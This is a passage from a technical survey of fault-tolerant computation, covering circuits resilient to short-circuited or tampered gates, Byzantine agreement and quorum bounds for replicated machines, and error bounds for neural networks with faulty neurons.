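Alice and Bob use the formula to find a position where their inputs differ, starting at the output gate and moving down. At an AND gate, Alice chooses a branch that is 0 on her input x, and at an OR gate, Bob chooses a branch that is 1 on his input y. Every gate they visit is therefore 0 on x and 1 on y, and so is the variable (or negated variable) they reach at the bottom. For example, suppose the formula is (a OR b) AND c, Alice has 0, 0, 1 and Bob has 0, 1, 1. Alice chooses (a OR b) at the AND gate, and Bob then chooses b at the OR gate. Their inputs differ at b, which is 0 for Alice and 1 for Bob.

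The translation also works in reverse. Any set of rules that always finds a differing position becomes a formula if we turn each of Alice's moves into an AND gate and each of Bob's into an OR gate. A short-circuited gate then corresponds to a message that an adversary has altered, and both players see where the altered message took them. The task is then to design a conversation that still finds a differing position when messages are altered, and to translate it back into a formula. The seven-gate tree corresponds to such a conversation, in which Alice says "left" three times and one altered message can't change the majority.

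For a general formula, repeating every message would be wasteful, so Kalai and colleagues let the players back up. Each message is "left", "right" or "back". A player who sees that the current position conflicts with their own earlier choices says "back", which moves them up two levels.

The figure of 1/6 comes from counting steps. An altered message uses up one step and undoes at most two steps of progress, so correcting for it requires at most three extra steps. The conversation must tolerate e altered messages from each player, or 2e in all, which takes 6e extra steps. The original formula of depth d takes another 2d steps, because it is padded so that the players alternate. The new formula therefore has depth 2d + 6e and tolerates e bad gates per path, a fraction that approaches 1/6 as e grows.

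A formula must be much deeper to tolerate a fraction of bad gates close to the limit. A 20-level formula must grow to 58 levels to tolerate 3 bad gates per path, or about 5%, and to 400 levels to tolerate 15%. A formula's size can grow exponentially with its depth, so "polynomial" here may mean a very high power.

### Why formulas stop at one fifth

A short-circuited AND gate can only turn the output from 0 to 1, and a short-circuited OR gate can only turn it from 1 to 0. On any given input, only one of these two kinds of fault does harm. Kalai and colleagues nevertheless counted all the altered messages together. Braverman and colleagues counted Alice's and Bob's separately, which raised the limit to 1/5.

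In their scheme, each message includes a pointer to the sender's last unaltered message, so the honest messages form a chain, which they compare to a blockchain. The adversary can start a false chain, but its budget is too small to make the chain long enough to mislead the players. The scheme also gives *less* speaking time to a player whose messages the adversary has altered often, on the reasoning that the adversary has already used much of the budget for that player.

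They also used parity as the hard function to prove that no formula of sub-exponential size can do better in general. In a conversation of 100 messages, for example, one player, say Alice, sends at most 20 of the first 40. The conversation is too short for Bob to convey his whole input, so two of his possible inputs, y and y′, lead to the same first 40 messages if Alice holds x.

Now suppose Alice holds a different input, x′. The adversary rewrites her first 20 or fewer messages as if she held x, then makes Bob's next 20 messages fit y and the 20 after that fit y′. If Bob holds y, only the second batch is false, and if he holds y′, only the first is. Either way, the adversary has altered at most 20 messages from each player, a fifth of the total, and Alice sees the same conversation. Braverman and colleagues show that for some inputs, no answer is right in both cases. If Bob sends more messages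 after those 40, a similar attack fools him instead.

### Circuits that reuse results

A formula is a tree, so the players can tell from their position the whole path they took. In a general circuit, many paths can lead to the same gate, so a player who notices an error may not know which gate to return to. Expanding the circuit into a formula would solve this, but the formula can be exponentially larger than the circuit.

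*Circuits Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Efremenko, Haeupler and colleagues, 2022) gave the first solution with manageable overhead. Its players remember earlier positions about 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps back. An early version of the work, *Coding for Interactive Communication with Small Memory and Applications to Robust Circuits*, had used the same technique for conversations over noisy lines. If the adversary causes a detour, some remembered position lies not much further back than where the detour began, so the loss stays in proportion to the number of altered messages. If the positions were widely spaced, a few alterations could force the players to go back a long way.

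The resulting circuit computes correctly even if 1/51 of the gates on every path are bad, and it is only a constant factor deeper than the original. But it is much larger. The players' only memory is their position in the new circuit, so the circuit needs a separate gate for each combination of remembered positions. If the original has 1,000 gates, six remembered positions already give 10¹⁸ combinations. In general, a circuit with s gates and depth d grows to s^O(log d) gates, which is more than any polynomial. Efremenko and colleagues conjectured that some circuits can't avoid this growth.

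### The confidence counter

Kalai and Saxena disproved the conjecture for polynomial-size circuits whose depth is at most a fixed power of log n, where n is the number of input bits. Such circuits define the class NC, which is roughly the set of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. The new circuits have polynomial size and still compute correctly when a constant fraction of the gates on every path are short-circuited.

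The basic version of their method stores only two positions, the current one and a *candidate* for the next. A counter records how much confidence the players have built up, and each layer of the original circuit has a threshold that the counter must reach before they may enter it. At each step, the players do one of the following:

- If the current position looks wrong, they lower the counter by 1. If it reaches zero, they discard everything and start again from the top.
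- If the position looks right but the counter has fallen below the threshold for the current layer, they raise it by 1.
- If the counter is exactly at that threshold, they choose a candidate for the next layer and raise the counter by 1.
- If they already have a candidate, they check it, then raise the counter by 1 if it looks right and lower it by 1 if it looks wrong. They move to the candidate once the counter reaches the next threshold, and forget it if the counter falls back to the current one.

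The thresholds grow exponentially. If they double with each layer, entering layer 9 might take a count of 512 and entering layer 10 a count of 1,024. To make the players accept a false position in layer 10, the adversary has to push the counter up by 512 while honest checks push it down, which takes at least 512 altered messages. The players then have to count down from 1,024 to zero and climb back to 512, so they lose about 1,500 steps, roughly three for every altered message. If the thresholds instead grew by a fixed amount per layer, a few alterations late in the conversation could undo all the earlier work.

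Doubling at every layer makes the conversation exponentially long in the depth of the original circuit. The length is still polynomial if the depth is proportional to log n, but not if it is larger, such as (log n)³. For deeper circuits, the players also store a few checkpoints: the latest layer whose number is a multiple of log s, the latest that is a multiple of (log s)², and so on. The depth is at most a fixed power of log s, so a constant number of checkpoints is enough. When confidence runs out, the players return to a recent checkpoint instead of the top, which allows much lower thresholds and keeps the total length polynomial.

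The new circuit also has polynomial depth, so it loses the speed that is the main advantage of NC circuits. Kalai and Saxena did not try to optimise the fraction of bad gates, and the guaranteed fraction is smaller for circuits whose depth is a higher power of log n.

| Original circuit | Short circuits survived | Size of the new circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with s gates | e in total | O(e·s + e^1.59) |
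| Formula | under 1/10 of each path with two-input gates, under 1/6 with three-input gates | polynomial in s |
| Formula, best possible | under 1/5 of each path | polynomial in s |
| Any, with depth d | 1/51 of each path | s^O(log d) |
| Depth at most a power of log n | some constant fraction of each path | polynomial in s |

For general circuits, Kalai and Saxena left open whether polynomial size is enough. A proof that it isn't would be a major result, because it would also show that some polynomial-size circuits have no equivalent in NC. Otherwise, one could convert every circuit to an NC circuit and then apply their theorem. The largest tolerable fraction for general circuits is also unknown. The methods for formulas come with efficient procedures, but the proofs for general and NC circuits show only that a resilient circuit exists, not how to construct it in time polynomial in its size.

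### What a limit per path excludes

A limit per path lets the adversary corrupt whole levels, as in the ten-level tree described earlier. In a resilient circuit 1,000 levels deep, a limit of 1/51 lets the adversary short-circuit every gate in 19 levels without changing the answer. But the guarantee no longer holds if 20 bad gates lie on one path, even if the circuit has billions of other gates and they all work correctly.

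This seems a poor match for many practical failures. Connected gates often sit close together on a chip, so damage to one spot can affect many consecutive steps. A processor reuses the same adder throughout a program, and each use is a separate node in the computation graph, so one broken adder can corrupt a large share of the nodes on a path. An intruder who takes over the machine that handles an entire branch of a calculation may control a whole path. Before relying on these theorems, a designer would have to spread consecutive steps over components that are unlikely to fail together and make sure that a bad component can only repeat one of its inputs.

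### Accepting a looser answer

According to Gál's *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity*, earlier designs for faulty gates that can output anything included some perfectly reliable gates, but could tolerate only an exponentially small fraction of bad ones. Gál and Mario Szegedy studied circuits arranged in levels, where the adversary may corrupt a small constant fraction of the gates on each level in any way.

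This rule protects the output because the last levels of a circuit are small. If the fraction is one in a thousand, the adversary can't corrupt any gate in a level with fewer than a thousand gates. Gál acknowledges this and compares it to building the last few levels from more expensive, reliable hardware.

The adversary may also corrupt a small fraction of the input gates, so no circuit can distinguish inputs that differ in only a few bits. Gál therefore asks only for a "loose" version of the function. The circuit must output 1 whenever the function is 1, and 0 whenever the function is 0 on the input and on every other input within a certain distance of it. For example, suppose the function is 1 when at least 600 of 1,000 bits are 1, and the distance is 50 bits. The circuit must then output 1 for 600 or more ones and 0 for 549 or fewer, and may output either value in between.

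Gál and Szegedy achieved this for every *symmetric* function, one that depends only on how many input bits are 1. Their circuits have O(n) gates and O(log n) levels, within a constant factor of what perfect gates would need. The main component is a network that roughly sorts the bits using pairs of gates, in which an AND gate outputs the smaller of two bits and an OR gate outputs the larger. If one of the two bits is wrong, only one of the two outputs is wrong, so errors don't multiply as they do in von Neumann's executive stage. Each level adds at most as many errors as it has bad gates. The circuit then repeatedly halves the number of signals while preserving a large majority, until so few remain that the adversary can't corrupt any gate on the remaining levels.

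This probably doesn't extend to all functions. Gál shows that if an efficient procedure could make every circuit fault-tolerant in this loose sense, then P would equal NP. The proof takes a logical formula with n variables and adds n² more variables that must all be 1. It then runs the fault-tolerant circuit for this larger formula on an input of all 1s. If the original formula is satisfiable, some satisfying assignment of the larger formula differs from this input in at most n bits, a small enough fraction for the adversary to have altered, so the circuit must output 1. If the original formula is unsatisfiable, the larger formula is 0 on every input, so the circuit must output 0. Running the circuit once would therefore decide whether the original formula is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem.

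An error-correcting code can remove the looseness by keeping valid encoded inputs far apart, so that a loose answer on any of them is exact. Gál and Szegedy obtained fault-tolerant circuits for every function in this way, but their encoding includes a proof of the result, and the circuit mainly checks that proof. Whoever prepares the input does the hard part of the computation, and the adversary can't interfere with that step.

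### Detecting tampering

A designer who gives up on correct outputs under attack can still try to detect the attack. *Efficiently Testable Circuits* (Baig, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn any circuit into a larger one with the same function, together with a short list of test inputs. If an adversary has tampered with the wires, even with all of them, the circuit gives a wrong output on at least one of the tests.

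The overhead is modest. In one version, a circuit with a million gates grows to about 12 million and gains roughly 146 levels, 7 input pins and 16 output pins. The larger circuit needs 64 test inputs.

The first version assumed *conductivity*, meaning that when a gate's output branches to other gates (at most three), tampering changes the signal in the same way on every branch. *Efficiently Testable Circuits Without Conductivity* (2023), by the same group, drops this assumption. Both versions detect only tampering present during the tests, so an adversary can avoid detection by waiting until afterwards. Both also need someone trustworthy to compare the test outputs with the correct ones.

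*Tamper-resistant* circuits protect a secret, such as a cryptographic key, throughout their use. Kalai and colleagues describe two early designs. In one, by Gennaro and others, the adversary may alter the stored key in any way but may not touch the computation or a small piece of trusted hardware, which erases the key if it detects an error. In the other, by Ishai and others, the adversary may set wires to 0 or 1 or flip them, but must choose the wires without knowing the secret. *Securing Circuits against Constant-Rate Tampering*, by Dachman-Soled and Kalai, extends the second approach to an adversary who keeps tampering with a constant fraction of the wires. Such an adversary learns at most a logarithmic number of bits of the secret beyond what normal use of the circuit reveals, but can still flip the output wire at any time.

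## Proofs for machines that may send anything

Most theory about groups of machines allows Byzantine faults and collusion among the faulty machines. A single arbitrary fault can spoil a circuit's output, but a group of machines can survive many. The group can do this because each machine can compare messages from many others before it acts, and because the proofs assume that whoever reads the final answers is not faulty.

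In the literature, the minimum number of machines needed to tolerate f corrupted ones depends on the task. If a trusted reader collects answers from copies that all had the same input, 2f + 1 machines are enough. The minimum rises to 3f + 1 if the copies must first agree among themselves on the input.

### Reading answers and agreeing on inputs

If at most f of 2f + 1 deterministic copies are faulty, the correct copies form a majority, whatever the faulty ones send. A client can accept the first answer it receives from f + 1 copies without waiting for the rest, because at least one of those copies must be correct.

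This kind of replication requires deterministic copies, as Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić (2016) note in *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication*. If sound copies can give different acceptable answers, as language models often do, there may not be f + 1 matching answers.

The copies also need the same input, which a broken sensor may deny them by sending each a different reading. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, gave two conditions for majority voting to work:

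1. All sound machines use the same input value.
2. If the unit that supplies the input is sound, they use the value it sent.

Without the second condition, the machines could satisfy the first by ignoring the sensor and always using 0. Connecting every machine to the same wire doesn't guarantee the first condition, because a faulty unit can put a marginal signal on the wire that some machines read as 0 and others as 1. The machines have to exchange the values they received, and some may send false ones.

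### Why three machines are too few

Lamport and colleagues presented the problem as a story. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent. The commander stands for the input unit and the lieutenants for the machines that use its value.

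With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible if the messages are unsigned. Consider what Lieutenant 1 sees in two cases:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat.
- The commander is a traitor who tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and truthfully reports "retreat".

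Lieutenant 1 has to attack in the first case because the commander is loyal. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in the second case, and so has to attack there too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat in the second case, since a loyal commander might have given that order. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do different things in the second case.

The result extends to larger groups. If 3f generals could cope with f traitors, three generals could each play the parts of f of them, and the three would then cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also showed that more than two thirds of the generals must be loyal even if they only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

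Four generals can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it received, and each then takes the majority of its three values. If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 has the commander's order, a true report of it from Lieutenant 1 and a possibly false report from Lieutenant 3, so the majority is the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report truthfully. They therefore have the same three values, even if the commander sent them different orders, and reach the same decision. In a later note, Lamport credited Shostak with the first four-machine algorithm and Pease with its generalisation.

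With more traitors, a lieutenant may also lie about what it received, and may tell different colleagues different things. The others therefore treat each lieutenant's report as a new order and settle it by running the same procedure for one traitor fewer. The number of messages rises quickly. Four generals need 9 messages to cope with one traitor, seven need 156 to cope with two, and ten need 3,609 to cope with three.

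### What signatures change

The impossibility proof depends on Lieutenant 2 being able to misreport the order. Suppose instead that every general signs messages with a signature that nobody can forge and anyone can check. If a treacherous commander sends a signed "attack" to one lieutenant and a signed "retreat" to the other, the lieutenants exchange them and both learn that the commander is the traitor. They then apply the same fixed rule, such as retreating when orders conflict.

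The signed version works for any number of traitors. Lieutenants add their signatures to each new order and pass it on, and the process ends after an order has collected f + 1 signatures. If a traitor reveals a second order to only one lieutenant at the last moment, that order already carries the signatures of the commander and f lieutenants. If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 lieutenants are, so at least one of the signers is loyal and has already sent the order to everyone.

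Even with signatures, anyone reading the results still needs a majority of the copies to be sound. Signatures guarantee that all sound machines use the same reading from a sensor, but that reading may still be nonsense. For important inputs, Lamport and colleagues recommended using several separate sensors and running the algorithm once for each, so that every machine combines the same set of readings.

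Both versions also assume that a machine can tell when a message is missing. In practice, the machine waits for a fixed time and then gives up, which is safe only if sound machines always answer within that time.

### Overlapping quorums

Messages on the internet can take arbitrarily long to arrive. An attacker can also delay them, and slowing a working machine is usually easier than breaking into it. Castro and Liskov therefore designed the protocol PBFT (*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, 1999) so that it never reaches conflicting decisions, however slow the network is. It relies on timing only to make progress.

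The minimum of 3f + 1 machines applies here too, even with signatures. A group of n machines must be able to act after receiving n − f replies, because f machines may be faulty and never reply. But the f missing replies may be from correct machines that are only slow, and f of the replies received may then be false. The correct replies must still outnumber the false ones, so n − 2f must be greater than f, which makes n at least 3f + 1.

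We can also derive the bound from the overlap between two *quorums*, sets of machines large enough to decide. Any two quorums of n − f machines share at least n − 2f members. If n − 2f > f, at least one shared member is sound, and it won't vote for two conflicting values. With four machines and f = 1, any two quorums of three share at least two machines, and at least one of those is sound.

With only three machines A, B and C, quorums have two members. If C is corrupt and messages between A and B are slow, C can sign "attack" with A and "retreat" with B. The contradictory signatures prove that C is corrupt, but A and B have already acted by the time they compare them.

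Larger quorums make conflicting decisions less likely, but they also let fewer silent machines block a decision. With ten machines and quorums of eight, any two quorums share at least six machines, so even five faulty machines cannot produce conflicting decisions. The system keeps working if two machines are silent, but three can halt it. Researchers call avoiding conflicting decisions *safety* and continuing to reach decisions *liveness*. For networks without a reliable limit on message delay, *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) gives the general rule that the fraction of faulty machines at which safety may fail plus twice the fraction at which liveness may fail cannot exceed 1. The balanced choice is one third for each.

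### How timing and the kind of fault set the number

Porto, Leitão and colleagues (2015), in *Visigoth Fault Tolerance*, combined the main cases in one formula. A group needs at least

n = u + min(u, s) + o + 1

machines, where u is the number that may be faulty in any way, s is the number of sound machines that may be too slow, and o is the number of faulty machines whose wrong messages may support one another. Setting these to their extremes gives the standard bounds:

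| | Crash faults | Byzantine faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sound machines always answer in time | f + 1 | 2f + 1, with signatures |
| Any sound machine may be slow | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

The entry 2f + 1 is consistent with the signed algorithm, which works for any number of traitors, because the two apply to different problems. The algorithm distributes a single commander's order, while the formula is for a group whose members each propose a value. These members must adopt any value that all the sound members propose, which requires a sound majority.

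The formula also covers cases between the extremes. Porto and colleagues had data centres in mind, where most messages arrive on time and wrong values usually come from corrupted data. Two machines with corrupted data rarely produce the same wrong value, whereas an attacker can make all captured machines agree on one. If two machines may be faulty, one sound machine may be slow and no two faulty machines support the same wrong value, five machines are enough, rather than seven. If more machines are slow than the designer assumed, perhaps because the network has split, two groups may each treat the other as crashed and make separate decisions.

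A faulty machine does less harm when it sends the same wrong value to every receiver than when it sends different values to different receivers. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) uses this difference to tolerate two kinds of fault at once. Fewer than a third of the machines may be Byzantine, and nearly another sixth may have temporary faults that make each of them broadcast one wrong value to all. In a group of 60, 19 machines can be Byzantine and 8 more can have temporary faults, for a total of 45%.

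### Designs that need fewer copies

PBFT has a *primary*, a machine that assigns each request a place in the queue. The primary may lie, so the others exchange two rounds of votes before they carry out a request. The first round ensures that no two requests get the same place, and the second preserves the order if the group replaces the primary. The client accepts a result once f + 1 copies have sent it. Castro and Liskov used PBFT to build a file system that was only 3% slower than a standard one without copies.

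The copies use the most resources. Castro and Liskov recommended giving each machine different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators so that one attack could not defeat them all. *The Bedrock of Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2022) lists the usual ways to reduce the number of copies below 3f + 1. Trusted hardware reduces it to 2f + 1, and adding standby copies reduces it to f + 1 as long as nothing fails.

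Some designs use separate groups of machines to order requests and to carry them out. In *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003) used 3f + 1 machines for ordering but only 2g + 1 for execution, where f and g are the numbers of faulty machines allowed in the first and second groups. To tolerate one fault in each group, this design needs four ordering machines and three that run the application. The ordering software is the same for every service, so a company that wants independently written versions of its application pays for three instead of four.

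In *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution*, Wood, Singh and colleagues (2011) reduced the number of active copies to f + 1. If all of them agree, the answer is right, because at least one copy is sound. If they disagree, the system starts more copies, so a malicious copy can cause a delay by disagreeing.

Trusted hardware reduces the number of machines needed by preventing a machine from sending conflicting messages. Veronese, Correia and colleagues, in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, gave each machine a tamper-proof counter that stamps every outgoing message with the next number and signs the result. The counter never gives two messages the same number, so a faulty machine can't send different versions of message 12 to different machines. Quorums of f + 1 out of 2f + 1 machines are then enough. Two quorums may share only a single faulty machine, but that machine has to send both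 the same message. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) proves that this saving requires at least 2f + 1 machines to have such a component.

Smaller quorums can leave the client waiting. As *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) points out, f of the f + 1 machines that commit a request may be malicious and never reply. The client is then guaranteed only one honest answer but needs f + 1 matching ones.

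The design also depends on the counters working correctly. Veronese and colleagues call this an additional point of failure, mainly where an attacker can physically reach a machine. In a *rollback attack*, the attacker restores an old saved state, after which a counter may issue the same number twice. A related kind of system runs the entire protocol inside trusted hardware, and according to *Chimera* (2026), most such systems do not account for rollback attacks. *TeeDAO* (2026) reviews other designs that spread trust over several types of secure hardware in case an attacker fully breaks one.

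### Sound machines that forget

A limit of f faults over a system's whole life is hard to keep, because an attacker can break into one machine after another. Castro's doctoral thesis, also called *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, describes a version of the protocol that regularly restores every machine to a clean state. The limit of one third then applies to each short period between recoveries.

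Recovery can itself introduce a fault. *When Can Stateless Recovery Defeat Byzantine Quorum Safety?* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) studies a sound machine that loses its record of past votes but keeps its signing key. Suppose there are seven machines, two of them malicious, and a quorum is five votes. One sound machine votes for x together with the two malicious machines and two other sound machines, so x has a quorum. The first machine then crashes, loses the record of its vote, and votes for y with the malicious machines and the remaining two. Both x and y now have valid quorums, although no more than f machines were malicious.

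Two conflicting quorums can form in a group of 3f + 1 machines only if at least f + 1 of them are Byzantine or have recovered without their records. A group that already has f Byzantine machines therefore cannot tolerate even one other machine losing its records. Mallick and Chebolu propose that each machine store its vote permanently before sending the signature. They note that PBFT's recovery scheme already saves the necessary records.

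### Who reads the result

Published papers give both 50% and 99% as the share of corrupt machines that a protocol can survive, sometimes under what look like the same assumptions. In *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, Sridhar, Tas and colleagues traced the difference to the clients, who read the result but don't vote on it. The 99% figure, which stands for any share short of all the machines, holds if messages arrive within a known time and clients are always online and pass on what they receive.

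A merchant who checks a payment ledger only during business hours doesn't meet these conditions. If half the voting machines are corrupt, they can simulate two complete histories that each look like the work of honest machines, and show a different one to each of two merchants. Neither merchant can tell that the history it sees is false. For such clients, the limit on corrupt machines is therefore just under 50%.

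A client that has been online throughout has a record of when each message arrived, so it can reject a history that turns up late. By forwarding messages, it also stops the attacker from showing different clients different things. Both abilities are necessary. Sridhar and colleagues proved that clients that only listen gain nothing from being always online. Clients that forward messages but are sometimes offline can have either safety or liveness against 99% corruption, with the other property holding against 49%. If messages have no reliable time limit, the type of client makes no difference.

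These figures concern agreement on a list of transactions. A client who has the right list can compute the account balances from it, but one who asks the machines for the balances still needs most of those that answer to be sound. High resilience figures for ledgers therefore don't apply to a group of machines whose computation the client can't repeat.

### Running a circuit on groups of machines

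Byzantine agreement can also protect a computation at every step. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Evaluation of an Algorithm for Self-Healing Computation*, Saad and Saia run a circuit of m gates on n machines when an opponent controls slightly less than a quarter of the machines. They assign each gate to a group of machines whose size grows in proportion to log n. Every machine in the group computes the gate and sends the result to every machine in the next group, which takes the majority of what it receives. The final group's answer travels back to all n machines in the same way.

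This is similar to von Neumann's multiplexing, with machines in place of wires. It avoids the problem of the last gate because no single machine produces the output, but each recipient must still compute its own majority correctly.

The opponent may control any machines, but it must choose them before the algorithm starts and cannot see the random choices of the sound machines. Otherwise it could take over the majority of one group and change that gate's output. If 20% of the machines are corrupt, a random group of 13 has a corrupt majority with probability 0.7%, which is too high for a circuit with thousands of gates. For a group of 100, the probability is below one in a billion.

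The scheme needs on the order of (m + n) log² n messages. To send fewer, Saad and Saia's version has a single leader compute each gate and checks the work only occasionally. If a check finds an error, the algorithm looks for two machines that accuse each other and excludes both from the computation, since at least one must be corrupt. For 8,191 machines, this reduced the number of messages by a factor of 425. Some wrong results go undetected before all the corrupt machines are excluded, so this version suits a computation that runs many times and can tolerate a limited number of errors.

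### Replacing f with failure probabilities

None of these guarantees holds once more than f machines fail, and real machines fail by chance. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should replace f with each machine's probability of failure, estimated from data on its type, age and location.

They calculated that Raft, a popular protocol for crash faults, works with probability 99.97% on three machines that each fail with probability 1%. The 0.03% chance of failure is 3p² − 2p³, the same as for three copies and a vote. Nine machines that each fail with probability 8% do equally well. If these less reliable machines cost a tenth as much each, the nine cost about a third as much as the three.

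The results for PBFT, again with a 1% chance that each machine fails, are less intuitive:

| Machines | Quorum | Faults tolerated (f) | Safe | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 99.9990% | 99.90% |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 99.99993% | 99.995% |

Adding a fifth machine to a group of four makes conflicting decisions about 60 times less likely, even though f, the usual count of tolerated faults, is still 1. Five machines are also less likely than seven to reach conflicting decisions. In both groups, any two quorums share at least three machines, so a conflict requires at least three faulty machines, and that many faults are more likely among seven machines than among five.

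Frank and colleagues also suggest much smaller quorums. In a group of 100, PBFT requires 34 machines to request a new primary, so that at least one of them is sound. If each machine fails with probability 1%, at least one of five machines chosen at random is sound with probability 99.99999999%.

The calculations assume that machines fail independently. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that attacks often compromise entire classes of machines, for example when someone finds a flaw in one type of secure hardware, and that modelling such correlated failures is an open problem. With independent failures, the five-machine group is unsafe with probability 0.001%, but adding a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single attack captures all five raises this to about 0.1%.

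It is also unclear where the probabilities for attacks would come from, since an attacker may leave a machine alone for years and then take it over on the day it matters. Frank and colleagues propose assigning lower probabilities to parties with long-standing contracts and higher ones to members from an enemy state. Such numbers may be sensible judgements, but they aren't failure statistics. The five randomly chosen machines also give no protection if the attacker can identify and reach them in time.

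Randomness is more dependable against an attacker when the protocol supplies it. *Probabilistic Byzantine Fault Tolerance (Extended Version)* (2024) describes a protocol with random quorums that other machines can verify. It uses about a fifth as many messages as PBFT and is safe with high probability if a large majority of the copies are sound, but it assumes a weaker opponent than PBFT does. For *QScale* (2025), another protocol of this type, the probability of a safety violation falls exponentially with the square root of the number of machines. Both protocols still assume a limit on the number of corrupt machines, and they make it hard for the opponent to predict which machines will vote on what.

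### When more than f machines fail

Traditional proofs don't cover what happens once a group has more corrupted machines than it can tolerate. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden asked whether an attacker strong enough to cause one conflicting decision can keep causing them forever. In many protocols, a conflict leaves evidence of who caused it. If two quorums, each with more than two thirds of the machines, have approved conflicting decisions, then more than a third of the machines have signed both, and their signatures prove that they broke the protocol.

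Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's recovery procedure removes the guilty machines, returns to an earlier point in the record and restarts the protocol with the rest. If a third of the machines are removed, the protocol can again tolerate just under a third of the remaining machines being corrupt. Causing a second conflict therefore takes at least 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 5/9, of the original machines. An attacker with less than 5/9 can cause at most one conflict, and an attacker with less than two thirds can cause at most two. Both figures are the best possible for protocols that stay live when just under a third of the machines are corrupt. Above two thirds, no such protocol can limit both the number of conflicts and how much of the record they undo.

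The procedure needs a known limit on message delays around the time of the attack, though the limit can be far longer than normal delays. It undoes only decisions from the last two periods of that length. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that without a limit, no protocol can guarantee that old decisions will stand. Recovery also helps little if someone has already acted on a decision and can't reverse the action. And in Mallick and Chebolu's example, a sound machine that has lost the record of its vote may sign conflicting votes, leaving the same evidence of guilt as a malicious machine.

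## Proofs for neural networks and averages

Voting works best when uncorrupted copies give identical answers. The output of a neural network, like an average of measurements, usually only has to be close to the right number. Such computations can tolerate some corruption without a vote if the total error stays small enough to ignore. How much they can tolerate depends mainly on how far one corrupt part can shift the result.

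### Spare accuracy as redundancy

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui treat each neuron as a separate machine that can fail. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies an *activation function*, which turns the sum into an output between 0 and 1. The network's final output is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. A crashed neuron counts as sending 0.

The network must approximate a target function to within ε on every input. If it has more neurons than this requires, it may come within a smaller distance ε′. Failures can then add up to ε − ε′ of error without pushing the network past ε, so this margin takes the place of spare copies. A network with the fewest neurons that can reach ε has no margin and cannot tolerate even one crash.

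No margin is large enough if a Byzantine neuron's output is unbounded. Suppose the neuron is in the last layer, its output weight w is nonzero, and the rest of the network contributes R. If the neuron sends v, the final output is R + wv. An opponent can choose v to make this any number, however many sound neurons there are.

This proof works only if the bad neuron is in the last layer. A value from an earlier layer passes through activation functions that never output more than 1. If that value is infinite, it may push every neuron in the next layer to 0 or 1, which could easily ruin the answer, but the final output stays within fixed limits.

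### One layer

With a single layer of neurons, a crash removes at most w_max from the output, where w_max is the largest output weight in absolute value. The network therefore tolerates any number of crashes up to

(ε − ε′) / w_max

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that this bound is tight. In the worst case, the crashed neurons all have the largest weight and would have sent values close to 1, so their errors add up.

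Suppose the output weights are at most 0.001 and the margin is 0.05. The network then tolerates 50 crashes. If a Byzantine neuron can be off by at most 2, it shifts the output by at most 0.002. The theorem for Byzantine neurons requires the total error to be strictly below the margin, so it guarantees that the network tolerates 24 such neurons. If a neuron can be off by 100, it alone can shift the output by 0.1, so the network tolerates none.

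With weights this small, a network needs about 1,000 neurons to produce outputs close to 1, so 24 bad neurons are about 2.4% of the total. Doubling the number of neurons and halving the weights raises the number of tolerable bad neurons to 49 but barely changes the percentage. When all the weights are equal, the tolerable fraction is roughly the margin divided by the largest possible deviation, regardless of the number of neurons. This fraction can be far smaller than the nearly one half that a majority vote tolerates.

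El Mhamdi and Guerraoui define C as a bound on the value a Byzantine neuron sends, but their proof uses it as a bound on how far that value is from the correct one. If C is 2 and a neuron that should send 1 sends −2, it is off by 3. With a weight of 0.001, it shifts the output by 0.003, but the formula allows for only 0.002. Defining C as the largest deviation, or replacing it with C + 1 in the formula, fixes the mistake. In the example, a limit of 2 on the values sent guarantees tolerance of only 16 bad neurons. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui state a related theorem, on rounding errors, in terms of deviations, so it does not have this problem.

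### Several layers

For deeper networks, they bound the output error by a quantity they call the *Forward Error Propagation*:

Fep = C · Σ f(l) · K^(L−l) · w(L+1) · Π [N(k) − f(k)] · w(k)

The sum runs over the layers l from 1 to L. For each l, the product runs over the later layers k, from l + 1 to L. The symbols mean the following:

- C is the largest deviation of a bad neuron.
- L is the number of layers.
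- N(k) is the number of neurons in layer k, and f(k) is the number of bad ones among them.
- w(k) is the largest weight, in absolute value, on any connection into layer k, and w(L+1) is the largest output weight.
- K is the steepest slope of the activation function, called its Lipschitz constant. For the standard S-shaped sigmoid function, K is 1/4.

The network tolerates the failures if Fep is below ε − ε′.

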